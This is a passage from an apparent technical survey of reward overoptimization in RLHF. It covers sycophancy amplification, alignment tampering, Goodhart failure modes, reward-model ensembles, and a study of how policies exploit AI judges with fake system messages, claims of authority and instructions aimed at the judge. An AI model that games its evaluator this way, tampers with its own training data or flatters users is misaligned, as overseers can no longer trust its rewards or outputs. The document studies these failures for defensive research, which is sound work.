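Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the reversal can also go the other way. In their example, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99 percent of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1 percent have a reward of 3. Weak optimization increases agreement, but at strengths above about 2.2, the few high-reward corrections gain enough weight that agreement falls below its starting level.

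Best-of-n has its own version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. Ignoring ties, that output beats n − 1 other samples with probability Uⁿ⁻¹, and the change in any behaviour is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

This result depends on how the reward model ranks the outputs, not on how far apart it scores them. It describes the procedure exactly, unlike the formula for the optimal policy, which PPO only approximates.

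### A worked example

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 60 percent of mixed pairs, whichever two answers they see. If corrections have a reward of 0, agreeing answers then have a reward of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose also that the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, so the odds of agreement are 3 to 7. Each unit of optimization strength multiplies these odds by 1.5.

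| Optimization strength β | KL penalty weight | Agreeing answers | Mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | – | 30.0% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 39.1% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 76.5% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 0.39 | 1.01 |

The theorem gives the same figures. At a strength of 1, the average weight is 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so the overall average, Z, is 1.15. The share of agreeing answers therefore rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points.

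Mean reward rises throughout, while the share of answers that correct the user falls from 70 to 4 percent. At the exact optimum, mean reward can never fall as β increases, because its derivative with respect to β is the variance of the reward under the current policy, which is never negative. Someone watching only the reward would see steady progress. A KL divergence of 1 would not cause concern either, since best-of-6 sampling moves a policy about as far.

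Raters' 60 percent preference for agreement is slight, but optimization can push the model's rate of agreement above 60 percent. The preference creates a gap in reward between the two answers, and the optimizer keeps shifting probability toward the preferred answer until the penalty stops it.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change also depends on p(1 − p) and conclude that a starting policy confident in its own knowledge "effectively eliminates" the amplification. This conclusion holds only for weak optimization. If the policy in this example began by agreeing 1 percent of the time, it would agree 1.5 percent of the time at an optimization strength of 1 but 37 percent at a strength of 10.

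The agreement rates in the table would stay the same if rewards varied among agreeing answers and among corrections, provided that the two distributions had the same shape and differed only by a shift of 0.41. Mean reward and KL divergence would then rise faster than in the table, because optimization would also favour the higher-scoring answers within each group. The agreement rate under best-of-n is more sensitive to this variation. With no variation, any agreeing answer beats every correction, so best-of-16 would select an agreeing answer over 99 percent of the time. If rewards within each group followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would do so only about 46 percent of the time.

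### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a test set built by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's view, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one, and it was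 similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

On the other 60 to 70 percent of prompts, correction received the higher reward. The theory therefore predicts that preference training will increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others. The net effect depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the starting policy agrees.

The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-n. They divided the prompts into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, then applied best-of-n to a different language model without the special instructions. As n increased, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. A version of this model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version without PPO across the full set of prompts.

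The best-of-n result is somewhat expected, because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers. Still, it shows that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to give carries over to answers another model gives without such instructions. The measured gaps may partly reflect style, since an instruction to support the user also makes answers more encouraging and less hedged. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no factual answer.

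The researchers used finished reward models in all of these tests, so they did not check whether the mixed-pair statistic of a set of labels predicts the gap in a reward model trained on those labels.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Raters might favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues call the second reason self-agreement. It should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the person who stated the belief is also the judge. The researchers conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than feedback from independent raters.

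If the conjecture is right, even a moderate difference between the two kinds of rater would matter. Suppose independent raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time and raters who wrote the prompts choose it 70 percent of the time. The reward gap would roughly double, from 0.41 to 0.85, and at a strength of 5 the policy in the worked example would agree 97 percent of the time instead of 76 percent.

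No one has tested the conjecture directly, but some evidence shows that people like agreement in their own conversations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

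Neither result distinguishes authors' preferences from those of independent raters, who might have liked the same answers just as much. A direct test would ask both groups to judge the same mixed pairs. The thumbs ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o update were the kind of feedback the conjecture concerns, but OpenAI published no comparison with independent raters.

### Bias that the raters do not prefer

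Preference labels can favour a behaviour even when raters dislike it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by manipulating the model that produces the answers for comparison. They define alignment tampering as a model under training influencing its own preference data, so that RLHF reinforces an unwanted behaviour. This does not require the model to detect that it is in training.

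They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer about equally often when a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the topic. The other was unhelpful or harmful and did not mention AI. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair.

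In 41.21 percent of pairs, the chosen answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.12 percent. Yet when the content was otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the word in 79.4 percent of pairs. Twenty human raters who judged 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.05 percent against 1.31 percent. The raters were choosing better answers, but a label does not record the reason for a choice, and a reward model fitted to these labels preferred the answer with "AI" in 76.9 percent of matched pairs.

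Optimization then amplified this tendency. On a general set of prompts, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19 to 100 percent under both PPO and DPO, and from 20 to 60 percent under best-of-16. Best-of-n also amplified nine other biases, including promoting Tesla, claiming that one sex is superior, and expressing a wish for self-preservation.

Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four independent ones, all of which scored answers without the word "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-n still increased the word's use. The covariance theorem explains why. In this policy's outputs, the word tended to appear in better answers, which the reward models scored higher. Using an evaluator that doesn't favor a habit therefore doesn't prevent optimization from amplifying it when the habit is correlated with quality in the policy's outputs.

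The strength of that tie made a large difference. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than those without it, best-of-16 raised their share from 11 to 33 percent, but when the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. The biased labels also affected models without the tie. PPO with reward models trained on these labels raised the share from 10 to 21 percent in an ordinary Qwen3-4B model and from 11 to 15 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. In a separate best-of-n experiment, favouring the word in 5 percent of the preference pairs was enough to raise its share.

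Measured quality rose along with the bias in these experiments, so they are not cases of divergence as defined here. They also began with an artificial and extreme correlation, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether anything similar arises in ordinary training. A milder correlation between agreement and quality seems plausible. If a model writes fluent agreeing answers and clumsy corrections, raters who care only about quality will pick the agreeing ones, and the mixed-pair statistic will be positive. A positive value therefore shows that labels favour agreement, but not why.

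Standard remedies for reward hacking reduced the bias only when quality also improved less. With repeated relabelling, the increase in the share of answers mentioning "AI" slowed substantially only in the fifth round, when quality also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, InfoRM and RRM, kept that share to at most 59 and 67 percent, but the policies trained with them beat the starting policy only 64 and 70 percent of the time. Policies trained with a third design, WARM, which did not stop the bias, beat it over 90 percent of the time.

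### Sycophancy from labels that favour correction

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to labels that favour agreement, but a model can become more sycophantic without such labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers challenged the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly, using 11 prompts such as "Are you sure?" It switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32 percent of the time afterwards.

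They then looked for the label bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. An AI judge classified 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6 percent of the time, so the labels strongly favoured correction in these pairs.

Blank and colleagues attribute the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often. DPO rewards whatever makes the chosen answers more probable under one model than the other, and that apparently includes a tendency to give in, even though the answers themselves rarely show it. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, which fell to 0.6 percent when the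 researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

This result contradicts the account of where the bias comes from. It doesn't contradict the covariance theorem, which holds for any reward, including the implicit one in DPO. The mixed-pair analysis assumes that the comparisons cover the relevant answers, but only 11 examples in the OLMo data involved a user correcting a fact, so the policy had to generalize beyond the labelled cases when responding to challenges.

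Sycophancy can also arise before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and shifted more if that person was a professor. They mostly did not abandon an answer when someone objected without giving a reason. This behavior appeared with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, before any preference training. Preference training with DPO then reduced this behavior in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in OLMo 2.

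Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, using questions about moral scenarios and an initial verdict that they wrote themselves. In most lineages, models already followed the user's opinion and abandoned the verdict before post-training, which then raised or lowered the average amount of these behaviours. The effect of an opposing opinion on the chance that a model changed its verdict shifted by a median of 11 percentage points between the base and final models. Which questions a model yielded on depended much more on its own post-training. The theory allows a change in either direction because it takes the starting policy's behaviour as given, and the change it predicts depends on the reward gap on each prompt.

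### A penalty on agreement

Because the covariance theorem does not depend on the source of the bias, a correction to the reward can in principle work whether the bias came from raters, from correlated quality or from the models that wrote the answers. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest such correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, they chose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. They proved that it is unique and that standard RLHF reaches it with the reward

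$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, λ is ln 1.5 at every strength, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30 percent. The penalty only prevents an increase, so whatever sycophancy the starting policy had remains. A separate λ for each prompt would be expensive to compute and might not generalize to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all prompts, but this limits agreement only on average, and it can still rise on some of them.

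The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement during training. Agreement can be implicit, for instance in a selective choice of facts, and hard to distinguish from neutrality. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Suppose that in the worked example the detector always misses the same fifth of agreeing answers. With λ still at ln 1.5, the policy would agree 50 percent of the time at a strength of 5 and 84 percent at a strength of 10, and the entire increase would consist of answers the detector misses. The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so a developer has to know which beliefs are false or risk penalizing agreement with users who are right.

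Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports the closest test, which predates their work. Papadatos and Freedman used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score how sycophantic an answer was from the reward model's internal activations, and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. They then used best-of-n, with n up to 32, to select feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As n increased, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the corrected reward.

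Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle. Best-of-32 is mild optimization, and reinforcement learning would give a policy more opportunity to find answers that the probe scores incorrectly. Shapira and colleagues consider it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy with a good detector. They leave to future work the harder question of whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of RLHF than cruder methods do.

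## Why evaluator errors grow as the model changes

An imperfect evaluator explains why quality improves less than the proxy reward indicates, but does not by itself explain why quality fell in the measured curves after enough optimization. Quality falls only if optimization favours the outputs that the evaluator overrates most.

### Noise slows improvement but does not reverse it

Suppose the proxy reward is an output's quality X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with quality. A reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so this error does not average out over repeated scoring. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues showed that the expected quality of an output with proxy reward s is

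$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

Selecting outputs for a high score favors both quality and errors that inflate the score, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward comes from higher quality. For example, if quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 outputs raises the proxy reward by 3.5 and quality by 1.8, while choosing from 10,000 raises them by 5.4 and 2.7. If the errors had four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of the gain would come from quality. This share is always positive, so quality keeps rising with the proxy reward.

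A similar result holds for training with a KL penalty, without assuming normal distributions. If quality and error are independent, the exponential factor in the exact solution splits into one part that depends only on quality and one that depends only on error, and the error part leaves the distribution of quality unchanged. Weakening the penalty then never lowers average quality, as long as large errors are rare enough for the average of the error part to be finite. Average quality can therefore fall only if errors are related to quality, or if extreme errors are far more common than a normal distribution allows.

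### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four forms of the law.

| Form | How the proxy fails | Typical effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | Rises more slowly than the proxy |
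| Extremal | The proxy tracks quality on ordinary outputs but not on the unusual ones that optimization reaches | Rises, then may fall |
| Causal | The proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it | Rises less than the proxy, or stalls |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the proxy | Hard to predict |

The same feature, such as length, can cause more than one of these failures. The failure is causal if a reward model rewards length itself because informative answers tend to be long, and the policy then adds words without adding information. It is extremal if extra length helps only up to a point, but a reward model fitted to short answers keeps rewarding it beyond that point. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expect the extremal form to cause most of the fall in quality.

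### Outputs unlike the training data

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the extremal form as a distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to outputs of the starting policy but use it to score outputs of later policies. Enough comparisons would solve this problem if the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly. Real reward models can't, so fitting produces a compromise that is most accurate on the kinds of output common in the data. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best compromise for the starting policy's outputs is generally not the best for a later policy's.

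The researchers' remedy is to refit the reward model during training on the same comparisons, with a different weight for each:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here π is the current policy, π_ref is the starting policy, and y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected outputs. A comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to produce both outputs. This weighting requires no new labels. Training then continues with the refitted reward model, and the KL penalty measures distance from the current policy instead of the starting policy.

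The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. After three rounds, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the dataset's own summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for standard PPO. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat them 79.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for GRPO. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 percentage points. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 Nano for both the training labels and the final verdicts, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

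It is less clear how much of this came from the weights. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6 percent of the time. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the new reference point. The reweighting was also very gentle. The raw weights vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. If none of the labelled outputs resemble what the policy now writes, reweighting can't help and new labels are needed.

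### A rare output with too high a score

Output quality can fall even when the proxy reward predicts it well for the starting policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy reward is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a feature that does not matter to users.

| Output | Starting probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
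|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst output but has the highest proxy reward. Because C is rare under the starting policy, the correlation between proxy reward and quality there is still 0.88, so the proxy would look good in a test on ordinary outputs. Gans compares the starting policy with the limit in which the penalty disappears, and the exact solution also gives the policies in between.

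| KL penalty weight | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

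At first, optimization mostly replaces B with A, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way left to gain reward is to replace A with C. The proxy wrongly scores C 0.02 points higher than A, and when the penalty is weak enough, even this small difference causes a large change in probability. As the penalty weakens, quality peaks at a penalty weight of about 0.035 and drops below its starting level at about 0.008, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

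Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with the inverse of the penalty weight. Independent errors are an exception, since they leave the distribution of quality unchanged.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors in Gans's example are small. A different problem arises if a few outputs have enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as is common for financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for every target M and every ε > 0, however small, there is a policy π with

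$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] > M \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) < \varepsilon$$

The proof makes very high-reward outputs slightly more common. Suppose the share of outputs with a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the share with a reward above 10 from 0.1 percent to 10 percent increases the mean reward by about 1.3, at a KL divergence of 0.37. Raising the share with a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand increases the mean by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.013. With a light tail, such as e^(−t), the same procedure would require a KL divergence close to 1 at high thresholds.

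If the heavy tail comes from errors and quality has a light tail, these policies gain huge rewards with almost no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty does little to prevent it because these policies incur almost no penalty.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Training reinforces only outputs that it samples, and a one-in-a-billion output will probably never appear. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy may then gain reward by making its errors more extreme and its outputs worse.

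They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then used the model's gradients to search for strings with exceptionally high rewards. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would have raised the mean reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Neither test suggests a heavy tail where it would matter, but 16,000 samples reveal little about one-in-a-billion outputs, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The theorem cannot apply to pass-or-fail verdicts or grades from 1 to 10, because bounded rewards have no heavy tail.

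Heavy tails also don't fully explain the observed falls in quality. If the errors are independent of quality, selecting for extreme rewards brings average quality back down to its starting level but not below it. Quality falls below that level only if the overrated outputs are worse than average, as C is. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a relation between error and quality explains Gao and colleagues' curves.

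That relation can be subtle. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, but noisy for mediocre outputs and exact for very good and very bad ones. Nearly all extremely high scores then go to mediocre outputs. As the score increases without limit, quality approaches the top of the mediocre range but does not improve beyond it, although they state that it returns to its average.

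### Deliberate search for errors

All of these mechanisms can operate even if the policy has no information about its evaluator. In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, the policy manipulates the proxy on purpose. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to do this because they considered them too weak. They warned that their fitted curves might not hold for more capable models, so the curves are a poor basis for predicting how current models would behave.

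Rarity could offer less protection against evaluator errors when the policy is capable. Ordinary training discovers an output like C only by sampling it, but a policy that can work out what its evaluator rewards could produce such an output on the first attempt. If the starting policy already does this, the KL penalty would not discourage it, because the penalty applies only to changes from the starting policy. The gradient-guided search shows how an outside program can look for errors, but it used strings that a language model would almost never write, so it is weak evidence about what a capable policy could find in fluent text.

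### When optimizing a proxy provably helps

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a condition under which a higher proxy reward guarantees higher quality. They require only that the two be positively correlated over the starting policy's outputs. For a language model that answers single prompts, their bound is

$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

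ΔQ and ΔR are the changes in average quality and average proxy reward since the start of training. Under the starting policy, quality and proxy reward have standard deviations σ_Q and σ_R and correlation ρ. Like KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy has moved, but it averages the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm.

One way to derive the bound is to split the standardized proxy into ρ times standardized quality and a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a policy at a given χ² can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so any further gain in proxy reward must come from the quality term.

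Gans's example shows how the bound works.

| KL penalty weight | KL divergence | χ² | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | +0.056 | +0.081 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.94 | +0.087 | +0.119 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.9 | +0.039 | +0.041 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 | 23 | −0.201 | −0.188 |

As C takes over, χ² grows much faster than KL divergence. The difference is even greater in the heavy-tailed example, where raising the share of rewards above 1,000 to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.013 but a χ² of about 1,000. A penalty based on χ² would therefore discourage policies that a KL penalty allows.

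Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL divergence and χ² penalties in RLHF, with a larger reward model as the reference. Without any penalty, training lowered the reference reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, it rose to 16.81 with KL divergence and 16.94 with χ². The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, although the χ² results were more consistent.

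The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because calculating ρ requires knowing true quality. A developer could estimate ρ from careful labels on the starting policy's outputs, but those labels have errors too. When the right-hand side is positive, the bound guarantees that quality has risen, but it does not guarantee that an improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when quality ends up below its starting level, so the term does not cover a policy whose quality has peaked and fallen but is still above that level.

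### What ensembles of reward models fix

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. If their errors differ, disagreement among them can reveal an output that only some of them overrate. Suppose five reward models each overrate one kind of bad output 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same output only 0.03 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, this happens 20 percent of the time.

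*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data but with different random seeds, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. It compared three ways to combine their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

With best-of-n up to 12,500, using the lowest score or the variance penalty prevented any visible decline in the reference reward, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the mean did not prevent a decline with those noisy labels, because one very high score can still raise the mean. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced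 performance.

The experiment could not test whether an ensemble corrects biased labels, because the reference reward model also supplied the labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of the three tasks in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a more cautious conclusion. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

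The accuracy of these reward models on ordinary test data varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and model size. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best outputs from the same 16 more than half the time. Their rankings agreed even less after RLHF, especially with a weak KL penalty. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, including on outputs that the other models scored much lower. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single reward model.

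Some errors remained because every member of the ensemble made them. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote too much. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that if the errors are unbiased, a large enough ensemble brings the policy to the quality that training on the true reward would achieve. They also proved that errors the members share persist. A bias in the labels can cause shared errors because every member learns from the same labels.

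Ensembles also have practical drawbacks. The Bradley-Terry formula lets each reward model add its own constant to all scores for a prompt, so the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps scores close to zero. Running several large reward models also takes more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both and that developers can add to an existing reward model.

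## Which evaluator weaknesses a model finds, and when

Training reinforces only the outputs a policy produces, so a list of a judge's weaknesses is not enough to predict which ones the policy will exploit.

### Exposure

In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to make this prediction before training. They measure how often the starting policy produces a given pattern (its propensity, p) and how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern (its false positive rate, FPR). With N outputs per training step, the pattern's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards it can expect to earn per step:

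$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether the answers were correct. The researchers also measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 patterns of worthless answer, including stray symbols, bare assertions of correctness and instructions to the judge. One judge almost never accepted any of them, while others accepted some patterns most of the time. The researchers tested six of the judges on ordinary answers too and found them 93 to 99 percent accurate, so that kind of test would not have revealed the problem.

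The policy by itself produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled outputs, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given an exposure of 0.03. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of them with each pattern. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, which varied each pattern's propensity while its false positive rate stayed the same.

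Of the 36 main runs, 33 used seeded policies and 3 were unseeded controls. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 outputs per step. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of outputs that were wrong, followed the pattern and passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false positive rate in 6, and the highest propensity in 2.

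Lyu and colleagues tested the product more directly in six further runs. In each run, they seeded only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Two of these runs, which used the same judge, show how the calculation works.

| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
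| A | Empty justification | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Empty justification | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In run A, the judge was more easily fooled by the empty justification, but the policy rarely wrote one. In run B, the policy wrote the fake system message more often, but the judge usually rejected it. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure became dominant.

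Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the onset step was about 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 2 took about 140 steps and one with an exposure of 4 took about 70. This makes sense if a pattern needs a few hundred rewarded examples to take hold. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step.

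A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was 97.9 percent accurate on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it was fine-tuned from. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The false positive rate was a much better predictor. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns almost as well as exposure did, and exposure's main advantage was in predicting which pattern policies would exploit first.

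Blocking a single pattern delayed exploitation only briefly. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern originally exploited first, and the model began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four repeated runs. In six runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often than the first also spread.

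The seeding limits what these results show about ordinary training. The unseeded controls, which used the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation in 300 steps, while all three matching seeded runs showed it. The experiment therefore shows which available pattern a policy exploits first, but provides little evidence of how often such patterns arise naturally. A larger policy could also find patterns outside the 14 on the list.

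### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained policies on a hard set of problems, of which the starting model solved about 17 percent, and an easy set, of which it solved about 76 percent. The policies exploited the judges in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often in both sets.

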